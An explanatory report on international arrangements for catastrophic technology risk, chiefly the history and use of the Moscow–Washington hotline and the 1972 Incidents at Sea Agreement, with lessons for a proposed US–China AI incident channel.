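# Hotlines, informal norms, narrow treaties and standing agencies for managing catastrophic technology risk

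## Four kinds of arrangement and how to compare them

Some technologies can do serious damage far outside the country that builds or owns them. Nuclear weapons are the best-known example, but chemical weapons, engineered pathogens and now advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raise the same problem. There is no world government to deal with it, so any restraint between countries comes from arrangements that governments make with each other, sometimes with those they regard as enemies. The practical question is what rival states can set up when a technology could cause a catastrophe across borders, and how soon.

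Governments have managed catastrophic technology risk in two broad ways. One is to make a limited, ad hoc arrangement for a single problem, usually after a scare and without a permanent organisation. This can be fast. The Moscow–Washington hotline started in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis (Miller, 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*). The other is to found a permanent international agency, which tends to take longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, was founded in 1957, four years after the Atoms for Peace initiative that led to it (Vermeer, 2024, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*). The choice is relevant again because the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Khaleej Times, 2026, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*).

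### The four kinds

Ad hoc arrangements include hotlines, informal norms and narrow treaties. Standing agencies make a fourth kind.

A hotline is a dedicated communication link between two governments or militaries for use in a crisis, such as the teletype line that first joined Moscow and Washington. An informal norm is a shared rule of conduct that does not legally bind the states that follow it. The 35 members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, for instance, voluntarily apply a common export policy to a list of missile-related goods. A narrow treaty legally binds its parties on a single activity or hazard. The 1963 test ban, for example, forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. A standing agency is a permanent international organisation with its own staff, budget and mandate, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical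 Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check that its 193 member states comply with the ban on those weapons.

The four kinds of arrangement differ by degree in how binding they are and how much permanent organisation they have. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) draws a finer distinction between obligation (whether a rule is legally binding), precision (how exactly it states what to do) and delegation (how much authority third parties have to interpret and apply it). Each can vary independently. The 1963 test ban is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise but explicitly not law.

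Delegation and permanent organisation are closely related but distinct, since a body can have an office and staff but no power to bind anyone. For example, the Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree standards for banks, has a permanent secretariat, but its conclusions have no legal force.

Such untidy cases are common. Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, compiled a dataset of 149 informal intergovernmental bodies, meaning groups of three or more states that meet repeatedly at a high level without a treaty or secretariat. They also listed 235 borderline cases. Some organisations have a secretariat but no treaty, or the reverse.

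Arrangements also move along the two lines over time. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding, but mostly in general terms. Two years later the Montreal Protocol added detailed rules, and a procedure for dealing with non-compliance developed later. Vabulas and Snidal (2011) argue in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* that some informal bodies do become formal but many stay informal for good, so a hotline or norm is not necessarily an early stage of an agency. Formalising a body can remove what made it useful, and some governments favour an informal body because it prevents the creation of a formal one.

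In the dataset, 32% of the informal bodies deal with security, compared with 4% of formal intergovernmental organisations, even though the high stakes might seem to call for binding arrangements. Vabulas and Snidal suggest that governments guard their freedom of action most closely on security, want to keep deliberations confidential, and work in coalitions that change too fast for treaties. These explanations are plausible, but they were fitted to the pattern and have not been tested. The count also excludes all two-country arrangements, including hotlines, and probably misses bodies that left little trace. Still, the pattern is consistent with the theoretical conclusion of Abbott and Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) that states often prefer softer arrangements, despite the real advantages of precise, binding obligations applied by a third party.

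### Five jobs

For most purposes, what an arrangement can do matters more than what kind it is. There are five distinct jobs: passing a message, setting a rule of conduct, reporting an accident, checking compliance and punishing a breach. Arguments about whether an arrangement "works" often go wrong because the two sides have different jobs in mind.

| | Pass a message | Set a rule | Report an accident | Check compliance | Punish a breach |
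|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Yes | No | Carries the report, creates no duty to send it | No | No |
| Informal norm | Through members' meetings, if they hold any | Yes, but not in law | By voluntary promise | Rarely | Only by what members choose to do |
| Narrow treaty | Can require a link | Yes, in law | Yes, if it contains the duty | Yes, if parties may inspect each other | Mostly left to the parties |
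| Standing agency | Yes | Can draft standards and apply treaty rules | Can receive and circulate reports | Yes, if it has inspectors | Seldom on its own authority |

A hotline does the least of the four arrangements. Miller calls it "simply a conduit", which leaders can use to send reassurance or threats, or not use at all. To make it an accident alarm, governments must separately promise to use it that way. The United States and the Soviet Union did so in a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, which named some of the circumstances for using the hotline and called for notice of activities, such as missile launches, that the other side could misunderstand. Such a promise is a notification duty, an obligation to tell other states promptly about a specified kind of event. Much of the difficulty is in specifying the event. For the new AI channel, the United States and China would have to agree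 how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, according to an analyst cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

Two rivals can check each other's compliance without an agency, though this is the job people most associate with agencies. Under the START treaties, which cut the American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear arsenals, each side inspected the other, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes. The original treaty allowed routine inspections, short-notice visits to suspect sites and, at certain facilities, round-the-clock monitoring by the other side's inspectors, who looked inside every vehicle and container big enough to hold a treaty-limited item. Satellites did much of the remaining monitoring, and each side agreed not to interfere with the other's monitoring. Disputes went to a joint commission of diplomats,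 officers and technical experts, which decided by consensus.

Verification was vulnerable because it required the continued consent of both governments. Russia halted on-site inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty of the series, in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep respecting the limits on warheads and delivery systems. The limits therefore survived for a time after verification stopped, but each side had much less evidence of whether the other was complying.

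Some treaties set binding rules but provide no formal inspections. The Soviet Union broke one of them, the Biological Weapons Convention, by running a weapons programme that stayed secret until defectors exposed it.

Nearly every arrangement is weakest at punishing violators. The IAEA cannot penalise a violator itself, but it can report one to the United Nations Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise force. The OPCW's members went further and suspended some of Syria's rights and privileges under the chemical weapons treaty. Both approaches have little effect on a government with powerful allies or a Security Council veto, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that international agreements remain hard to enforce when geopolitical tension is high.

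The Proliferation Security Initiative is an odd exception among the informal arrangements. The United States launched it in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction. It has no legal status, secretariat or headquarters, and its members decide case by case whether to take part in an exercise, yet according to Vabulas and Snidal it has organised significant seizures. A willing coalition can evidently do some enforcing without an agency, but stopping a smuggler's cargo is much easier than penalising a great power that has broken its word.

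### Confidence, verification and frontier AI

Two terms come up constantly in this field, and they name different answers to the problem of distrust.

A confidence-building measure is a step, such as regular meetings, that lowers the risk of misreading what a rival's forces are doing and why, without limiting its weapons. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Military Confidence-Building Measures* lists many, including hotlines, advance notice of exercises and missile tests, agreed procedures for incidents at sea, and invitations to watch manoeuvres. It uses the term more broadly than usual, to include some limits on troops and weapons. The think tank interface, writing about cyber conflict, describes such measures as a way to prevent escalation and keep governments talking when they trust each other least, rather than as an end in themselves.

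Verification means checking, by inspection, measurement or monitoring, whether a party keeps its commitments. The standard example is safeguards, the IAEA's system for making sure that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors account for the material and back up the figures with seals and cameras. A confidence-building measure can work on a rival's word, at least for a while, but parties need verification when that word is not enough.

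It also needs something to measure. Vermeer compared the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that effective controls have mostly applied to physical things, with knowledge and software far harder to govern. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars fall back on norms, transparency, confidence-building measures and networks of experts where formal verification proves intractable.

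This matters for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* explains that "general-purpose" models can do a wide range of tasks instead of one. The chips and data centres behind such a model are physical and can in principle be counted, but the finished model is a file that people can copy. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm, and it may leave nothing for a foreign inspector to examine.

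### Why rivals agree to anything

Even governments that fear each other have a reason to agree to these arrangements, which is to avoid a war that neither wants. Miller sets out this reasoning, which took shape early in the Cold War. Nuclear war would be so destructive that neither superpower was likely to start one deliberately, so if it came, it would probably come by accident or misreading. Suppose an unauthorised act or a technical fault on one side looks to the other like the start of an attack. Waiting to find out feels dangerous, so the government that feels threatened reacts quickly and hard. Its rival, which had intended nothing, sees an unprovoked attack and answers it. Each step is understandable given what each government knows, but together they lead to war. An American working paper of December 1962 made this argument, warning that mistaken assessments in a crisis could bring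 a "rapid and disproportionate response".

A little information at the right moment can break the chain, and it helps the sender as much as the receiver, so two governments can both gain from sharing it even if they compete over everything else. The strategist Thomas Schelling added that even after a war had begun, the enemies would need to talk to keep it limited and to end it, and they might have no way to do so unless someone had set one up beforehand.

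The shared interest covers disasters that would harm both sides, but not anything one side expects to gain from. Each side may also doubt what the other says. Miller concedes that a government bent on deception could use a hotline to deceive, and that leaders turn to hotlines when they trust each other least. Reporting an accident also shows a rival what went wrong and perhaps how the system works. These problems probably help explain why rivals so often begin with arrangements that require little of them.

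### The questions to ask of each case

A teletype hotline and an inspection agency are hard to compare without using the same criteria for both. Wasil and colleagues examined each agreement in their study for its purpose, core powers, governance structure and known cases of non-compliance. Those criteria suit treaties and agencies, but we need somewhat different ones to compare them with hotlines and norms and to find out how soon any of the four can be ready.

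- What prompted it? *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. If that is right, strong institutions for AI will come only after something has gone badly wrong, so any case that got going without a disaster is worth a close look.
- How long did it take? The answer depends on where the clock starts. The idea of a US–Soviet hotline was already around in 1958, so it took either five years or ten months. Agencies also go on acquiring powers long after they open. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points to the decades behind today's nuclear institutions and expects no sudden leap to equally strong ones for AI.
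- Who belongs? It may be two rivals, a club or nearly every state. Informal bodies are on average smaller than formal ones. A small group can usually agree sooner, at the price of leaving everyone else free to do as they like.
- What does it oblige members to do? This means what the text requires, which is separate from what states then do. Abbott and colleagues deliberately kept compliance out of their definition of legalization, because otherwise nobody could ask whether binding rules improve it. They also decline to assume that more law is better.
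- Who checks? Possibly nobody, possibly the rival, possibly a third party.
- How was it tested? A hotline that nobody has needed may be excellent or useless. For years the Biological Weapons Convention looked as if its parties were complying with it. Real crises, accidents and violations are much better evidence than quiet.
- Did it last? Vabulas and Snidal found informal bodies remarkably durable, and put this down partly to their low cost. But something that costs almost nothing to keep can survive for decades without doing much, so a long life counts for more when the arrangement has also come through a serious quarrel between its members.

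## The Moscow–Washington hotline

The hotline agreement was the first bilateral arms control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two countries made it because their leaders had struggled to get letters to each other in time during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

### Slow letters in October 1962

On 26 October 1962, with Soviet missiles in Cuba and American warships blockading the island, the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President John F. Kennedy outlining a way to end the crisis. According to the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), Soviet ships would bring no more weapons, the United States would promise not to invade, and Cuba would then have no need of Soviet military specialists. A messenger delivered the letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. (9:43 a.m. in Washington),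 and embassy staff translated and telegraphed it. The routing note in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962) shows that it went on to the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, about eleven and a half hours after delivery.

Both sides improvised ways to communicate. On 27 October Khrushchev broadcast a reply on Radio Moscow instead of waiting for diplomats to deliver it, according to *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon, 2020). At one point Kennedy and his advisers had contradictory letters from Khrushchev and, in Miller's account, had to guess what Moscow intended. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, gave the Soviet ambassador the number of a direct telephone line to the White House, according to *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*. On 28 October the president answered another broadcast before he had received its official text,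 as he acknowledges in the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962). Radio was quick, but allies, rivals and the press could hear the bargaining.

Slow communication was only part of the problem. Khrushchev had earlier given false assurances that he would not put missiles in Cuba, and Simon and Simon argue that this had undermined trust in every existing diplomatic channel between him and Kennedy. A faster line could fix the delay, but it was much less clear that it could make either leader believe the other.

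### An idea that waited five years

Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, had approached American officials with the idea of a direct line in 1958, according to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017). Gorkin suggested it to Khrushchev and Kennedy in 1960, and both were interested. The American secretary of state recommended raising it at the Vienna summit of June 1961, but nobody did. According to Gale's *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60*, a presidential task force supported the idea early on but did not persuade the military or the State Department.

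In 1962 the Soviet and American governments both formally proposed better communications between leaders, but only within draft treaties for general and complete disarmament. The Soviet measures could not be separated from the rest of that programme, according to the State Department history in *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. The American working paper of 12 December 1962 listed several steps for reducing the risk of war that governments could take together or one at a time, so the two sides could agree on communications without agreeing on disarmament. Moscow accepted the communications link on 5 April 1963, which surprised Washington. The two sides signed a memorandum on 20 June, and the line opened on 30 August.

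The missile crisis usually gets the credit for the hotline agreement, and it clearly changed minds. Separating the link from the disarmament package probably mattered too, because it gave the frightened governments something small enough to agree on. Kennedy (1963) called the result "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that broader measures would follow.

### How the line worked

The Moscow–Washington hotline began as a teletype, a machine that prints text sent over a wire. As the communications history site Electrospaces (2012) explains, it has never been a phone line, although popular culture depicts it as a red telephone on the president's desk. The original proposal was for a telephone, but the planners feared that live conversation would produce hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslations. Text gave leaders time to think about what they were saying.

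The technical annex to the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (1963) routed the main circuit by wire from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier served as the backup and let the operators coordinate with each other. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, and each translated the messages it received. Each government gave the other four sets of teleprinters in its own alphabet and the coding tapes needed to read its messages. The Soviet Union paid for the wire from Moscow to Helsinki, the United States paid for the wire from Washington to London, and they shared the cost of the stretch in between.

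The legal obligations were much more limited than the technical ones. Each government had to choose an agency to run its end, keep the line working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its leader. Neither had to send a message, answer one or tell the truth. In its working paper, the United States had suggested reserving the line for emergencies, such as a military crisis that moved too fast for normal diplomacy, so that other uses would not make it less effective. It saw no need to list every such situation in advance.

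Washington's first test message was "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog's back 1234567890". According to Gale, Moscow replied with a poetic description of the sun setting over the city.

The two governments upgraded the hotline slowly. In 1971 they agreed to add two satellite circuits, which did not enter service until 1978. In 1983, after a study ordered by Congress, President Ronald Reagan proposed adding fax machines, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet* (1984). The machines were working by 1986 and let leaders send maps and drawings as well as text. Email followed on 1 January 2008.

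Miller described the line in 2020 as continuously operational since 1963. *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013), a magazine article that its publisher updated in May 2025, describes it as still in use. There is otherwise little firm public evidence of its status since 2020, and a line can work for years without any leader sending a message on it.

### What leaders have used it for

Simon and Simon count eleven known episodes in which the hotline was used during the Cold War. The first and best documented was the Six-Day War of June 1967, in which Israel, backed by the United States, fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan, backed by the Soviet Union. President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 19 messages in six days.

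Moscow and Washington did not use the line in the three weeks before the Six-Day War, when a warning might have done most good. Kosygin sent the first message on 5 June, about six hours after the fighting began. In 2017 Simon and Simon found this message oddly unhurried. Because it mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had already been fighting for hours, they suspected that Soviet officials had drafted it in advance, perhaps to buy time for the Arab armies. In 2020, however, they treated it as the start of a more trusting and cooperative tone, so the text alone is evidently not enough to establish what Moscow intended.

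The effects of some later messages are easier to see. On 6 June Johnson complained about Soviet press reports that American aircraft were taking part in the war, and pointed out that Kosygin knew where the American carriers were. American diplomats had already made the complaint to little effect. This time Moscow checked with its ships in the Mediterranean, which reported no such attacks, and the Soviet media dropped the charge. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. Johnson told Kosygin that the forces he was sending would only investigate. Kosygin, who first learned of the incident from this message, passed the assurance to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so, which was almost exactly how the line's designers had meant it to be used.

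Other messages had little effect. Johnson's reply on ceasefire terms reached Moscow on 6 June, after the two countries' UN ambassadors had begun the meeting it was supposed to influence. Late that night Kosygin wrote that he accepted the resulting resolution, but Johnson already knew that he did.

On 10 June, with Israeli forces advancing into Syria, Kosygin used the hotline to threaten that the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions", including military ones, unless the fighting stopped within hours. He warned that a clash between the superpowers could end in catastrophe. Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria but made no threats in his replies. He reported that Israel was about to stop and asked for Kosygin's help in reaching the Syrian government, which Kosygin gave. The leaders exchanged six messages in little more than three hours.

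Historians disagree about how much credit the line deserves for that day. Miller thinks it intensified the crisis at a critical moment, and notes that the crisis eased partly because Israel had finished taking the Golan Heights. Simon and Simon call the ultimatum reckless and credit level-headed American officials with the outcome, though they point out that Kosygin also asked for Johnson's views, which kept the conversation going. A private threat at least shows the other side how close war is, and Johnson was surely better off reading one than discovering Soviet troops in Syria. But a threat also forces a quick answer. Moscow had told a KGB officer in Washington to find out how the Americans would react to Soviet intervention, but the leaders exchanged messages so quickly that his lunch with an American official came too late to affect anything.

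American presidents have sent harsh messages too. During the war between India and Pakistan in 1971, Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, helped draft one to Moscow "to keep up the pressure", as he later wrote. Jimmy Carter claimed to have used the line for the toughest message of his presidency, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Presidents also used the line outside crises. Carter tried it in March 1977 to advance talks on limiting nuclear weapons, and Barack Obama reportedly used it to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in American elections.

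The hotline's use during the October 1973 war, in which Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, is the most puzzling. Ordinary diplomatic channels were by then faster, and President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used them for 22 of their 30 messages that month. They sent the other eight by hotline. The most dangerous message, a Soviet threat on 24 October to intervene alone, went through diplomatic channels, and the United States responded by raising the alert level of its forces.

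Brezhnev used the hotline on 23 October, when Israel broke a ceasefire the superpowers had just arranged, and again on 26 October, after the alert. Nixon replied quickly to the first message, accepted responsibility for Israel's conduct and agreed to a second United Nations resolution, but the fighting went on. Within hours of the second message, he reported that supplies had reached a surrounded Egyptian army.

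Simon and Simon argue that leaders used the hotline, even though it was slower than other channels, because it had become a symbol. A leader who used it was proposing that both leaders act for a while as if they trusted each other, and its privacy made that easier. This would explain why Brezhnev went back to it just when other messages had destroyed his confidence in Nixon. However, Simon and Simon deliberately chose two crises that ended in cooperation, so their cases cannot show that the hotline's symbolism led to cooperation. They also had to rely mostly on Western sources for the Soviet side.

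### When a reassuring message is worth believing

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when a message would reassure the government that receives it. Suppose a government detects something alarming, such as an unexplained missile launch, and thinks there is a 20% chance that it is an attack. Out of 1,000 such events, 200 would be attacks and 800 would be accidents. If a rival that has had an accident sends a message saying so 95% of the time, the 800 accidents would produce 760 honest messages.

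Now suppose that attackers lie freely and send the same message 90% of the time. Attackers then send 180 of the 940 messages, so receiving one lowers the chance of an attack only from 20% to 19%. The government has learned almost nothing, even though the line worked perfectly. If attackers send the message only 20% of the time, 40 of the 800 messages are false, and receiving one lowers the chance to 5%. Silence would then come from 160 attackers and only 40 innocent parties, so it would raise the chance of an attack to 80%.

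| How often each side sends the "accident" message | Chance of attack after the message | Chance of attack after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent 95%, attacker 90% | 19% | 33% |
| Innocent 95%, attacker 20% | 5% | 80% |
| Innocent 50%, attacker 20% | 9% | 29% |

A message is persuasive to the extent that honest senders use it more often than dishonest ones. That difference arises if a lie is easy to catch, or if being caught would harm the liar later. A hotline does not create it by itself. Johnson's message about the carriers was persuasive partly because Soviet ships could check it. In this sense, a government can trust another without liking or admiring it, because it has checked the other's earlier messages and found them true.

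The last row shows why regular use matters. If innocent governments often fail to send or answer messages, as China has failed to answer some American calls, then silence means much less and even an honest message reassures less. Regular use gives each side practice and a record by which to judge the other. Simon and Simon warn that if leaders treat the line as one more diplomatic tool, using it may no longer signal an emergency. In 1967 Kosygin rejected Johnson's proposal for yearly summits, saying that Johnson could use the hotline whenever he wanted to talk. One solution is a separate channel for routine messages, which the superpowers created in 1987 with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

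The calculation has an unpleasant corollary. Once a government has come to expect a message, a broken line looks just like a guilty silence.

### The evidence, and whether the line would survive a war

No one can know how the 1967 crisis would have gone without the hotline, and there is little other evidence on whether it prevents wars. When Simon and Simon wrote in 2017, the messages from the Six-Day War were the only ones scholars could readily consult, and no earlier scholarly study had examined the line's role in any crisis. Governments that both want to avoid war are more likely to install a hotline and to settle a crisis peacefully, so a peaceful outcome does not show that the hotline caused it. Clingendael's *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* (2006) argues that governments have increasingly valued hotlines for prestige rather than for their usefulness in a crisis,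 which would explain why hotlines have spread without much proof that they work. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, concluded in May 2022 that crisis lines between nuclear powers had neither tempered nor resolved the war in Ukraine, though they might still help to limit escalation.

Defenders reply that a hotline does not need to work often to be worth having. Miller calls it an insurance policy and quotes the defence scholar Desmond Ball, who judged the costs of improving it "virtually insignificant" next to its possible use in a nuclear war. Suppose, again for illustration, that the yearly chance of a nuclear war is 1% and that such a war would kill 100 million people. A hotline that prevented one in 10,000 of these wars would save an average of 100 lives a year, which would justify the cost of its cables and operators.

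The argument holds only if the line does more good than harm. If the line made war even very slightly more likely, by speeding up threats as it did on 10 June 1967, the same arithmetic would count against keeping it. The record slightly favors the view that it does more good. The messages about the carriers and the *Liberty* cleared up misunderstandings, and no known threat sent over the line led to a war between the superpowers. This evidence seems strong enough to justify keeping something so cheap, but it is too weak to justify relying on it.

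The case is weaker for limiting or ending a war that has already begun, the use that Schelling stressed. The line has never been tested in a nuclear war, and the experts whom Miller cites doubted that it would survive one. A Harvard group warned in 1983 that it might not survive anything beyond the most limited nuclear exchange. Ball wrote in 1991 that it was not designed to work in a war at all. These judgements predate the email system, but more recent analysts have similar worries about nuclear communications in general. If the line did fail during a war, leaders would have few other ways to talk while many lives could still be saved.

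CATALINK, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, is a proposed last-resort communication system that several nuclear powers could share, in place of separate lines between pairs of them. It would use a mesh network, in which devices relay messages for one another so that no single cable or hub is essential. The designers want very simple equipment and an open design so that rival governments could inspect the system themselves. The institute was still promoting CATALINK as a blueprint in a December 2025 film, and it held a workshop on nuclear crisis communications in Geneva in February 2026. Nuclear-armed governments would have to adopt the system before it could help, and leaders could still choose not to use it, as in May 1967, when the Moscow–Washington line was working but neither side sent a message.

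## The Incidents at Sea Agreement and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

A hotline lets leaders talk once something has gone wrong. By the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft were getting so dangerously close to each other that the US government wanted rules to prevent accidents, which led to the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. A separate 1971 agreement required each government to report nuclear accidents. In 1987 the two countries agreed to open permanent offices, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, to exchange notices about missiles and many other matters.

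### Collisions in the 1960s

The Soviet Union started building its first large ocean-going fleet in the 1960s. Its ships then began to challenge the US Navy in the Atlantic, the Pacific and the Mediterranean. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, describe Soviet crews disrupting exercises, "shouldering" other ships, and shining lights and lasers at their bridges to blind the people steering. They add that the Americans also behaved this way.

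Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, recounts two of the worst cases. In the Sea of Japan, Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer *Walker*, which was trying to keep them away from an aircraft carrier during flight operations. On 25 May 1968, a Soviet Tu-16 bomber that had made several close passes of the carrier *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea on its way to make another pass, killing everyone aboard. Crews also practised mock attacks, which were especially risky because the targeted ship's captain might have only seconds to decide whether the attack was real.

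Washington had proposed talks in March 1968, two months before the bomber crashed, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A series of smaller incidents had therefore been enough to prompt the proposal, but Moscow did not accept until November 1970. Smith says in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that naval staffs needed only two nine-day negotiating sessions, because they kept the discussion practical and away from political attention. The American navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet fleet commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

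Both navies had something to gain. Pedrozo thinks the agreement raised the Soviet navy's prestige by giving it a relationship with its American counterpart that the Red Army lacked, and that both countries wanted free use of the oceans. The Americans had also become less confident. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996) records that in March 1971 their top admiral, Elmo Zumwalt, told a Senate committee that in a conventional war with the Soviet navy "we would lose". He had reason to sound pessimistic because he was speaking to the senators who set his budget.

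### Rules for captains and pilots

The Incidents at Sea Agreement regulates how the two sides' ships behave when they meet, but it does not limit how many ships either side may have or where on the high seas they may go.

Ships must stay well clear of each other and must not get in the way of the other side's formations, or of ships that are launching aircraft or refuelling. A ship may spy on another, but it must keep far enough away to avoid a collision and must not manoeuvre in ways that embarrass or endanger the ship it is watching. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or light up their bridges. Pilots may not simulate attacks or perform aerobatics over ships. A 1973 protocol extended the ban to mock attacks on non-military ships. The text gives no minimum distance, so commanders must use their judgement.

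The other provisions deal with communication. Ships within sight of each other use agreed signals to show what they are doing, including a special list for dangerous situations. A country planning an activity that could endanger ships or aircraft, such as a missile test, publishes a warning to sailors and pilots three to five days ahead. The warning gives the area and hours to avoid but need not describe the activity. When an incident occurs, each navy reports it through the other's naval attaché, the officer who represents that navy at its country's embassy.

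Finally, the two navies meet every year to review the incidents and discuss improvements. The agreement has no inspectors or penalties. If a captain breaks the rules, an admiral from the other navy will probably raise the matter with the captain's superiors at the next meeting. This is a mild sanction, but an ambitious officer would probably want to avoid it.

### Did the rules or détente reduce the incidents?

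The usual claim is that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. Pedrozo repeats it, citing a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral. This is weak evidence that the agreement worked. The figures come without a definition of an incident or a count for each year. Governments also tend to negotiate after unusually bad periods, so some improvement was likely anyway. Those two years were also the high point of détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers in the 1970s, so the two governments might have ordered their captains to avoid incidents even without an agreement.

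Better evidence comes from times when the agreement was in force but relations were bad. During the October 1973 war, for example, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships were in the eastern Mediterranean, yet Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them.

A longer test began with the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes what followed. In April 1980 the United States sent the *Harlan County* to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea, and accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days. The US Navy protested to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington. After two more incidents, the Navy's chief considered postponing the yearly review, due in Moscow on 12 May. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that if the review were postponed, the Soviets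 might call the agreement broken and demand to renegotiate it. The adviser also argued that the review was the proper place to complain about violations, and the Americans attended it.

The American delegates did refuse the more lavish entertainment. This annoyed their Soviet hosts, who kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Soviet delegates visiting the United States had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden centre in Virginia. The talks stayed cordial through 1983, one of the tensest years of the Cold War. That year Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when the Americans complained at a review about a pattern of harassment, "those practices stopped". After Soviet complaints, the US Navy had likewise changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers.

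Lehman's examples are the best evidence that the agreement itself made a difference, because détente was over and he could name practices that each side had changed at the other's request. The violations of 1980 suggest that politics mattered too, as does the timing of Moscow's reply to the American proposal. Moscow replied only after President Nixon had pushed for ratification of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, showed that he was serious about arms control.

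Incidents still happened when relations were good. In February 1988, two months after the superpowers had agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea. The Americans were asserting a right to pass through Soviet territorial waters, and the agreement covers only the high seas. Détente probably got the agreement signed, and the rules and reviews then probably did a good deal to keep incidents down. Nobody can say how much each contributed to the fall in incidents from 100 to 40.

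One common explanation for the agreement's long life is that professionals run it. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) attributes the agreement's success partly to the fact that naval officers, not career diplomats, manage it on both sides. A review of Winkler's book published by Air University, the US Air Force's college, adds that navies can coordinate because of political tension, not just despite it. That seems right for collisions, which no sailor wants, but it is less clear that professional contact can do much when a government takes a risk deliberately. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman 2023) reports more close contacts in European waters after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and notes that the 1972 model was not designed for heavily armed coastguards or cyberattacks on warships.

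### Reporting nuclear accidents and missile launches

The Accidents Measures Agreement, formally the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (September 1971), deals with events that could look like the start of a nuclear war. Each side promises to maintain whatever safeguards it thinks necessary against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. Each must also tell the other at once about any of the following that could create a risk of nuclear war: accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incidents that might involve a nuclear detonation, unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems. Urgent messages go by the hotline.

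The Soviet Union had wanted more, including joint action against attacks by third countries and restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft. The Americans preferred notification, which constrained neither side's forces.

The duty's weakness is that each government decides whether its own embarrassing accident must be reported. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early warning system falsely indicated that five missiles were coming from the United States, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Read plainly, the agreement covers this sort of event, but there is no public sign that Moscow reported it, and the story came out only in the 1990s. Reporting it would have revealed to the Americans that Soviet warning satellites were unreliable.

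India and Pakistan signed an agreement on missile tests in 2005 and a similar accidents agreement in 2007. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile that flew more than 100 km into Pakistan. The missile-test agreement does not cover cruise missiles. Alberque and colleagues report that India did not use its hotlines to warn Pakistan, and that it publicly acknowledged the launch two days later. A notification duty can easily fail to cover the accident that actually happens, which is a problem for using the 1971 agreement as a model for AI, as Ruhl (2024) does in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*.

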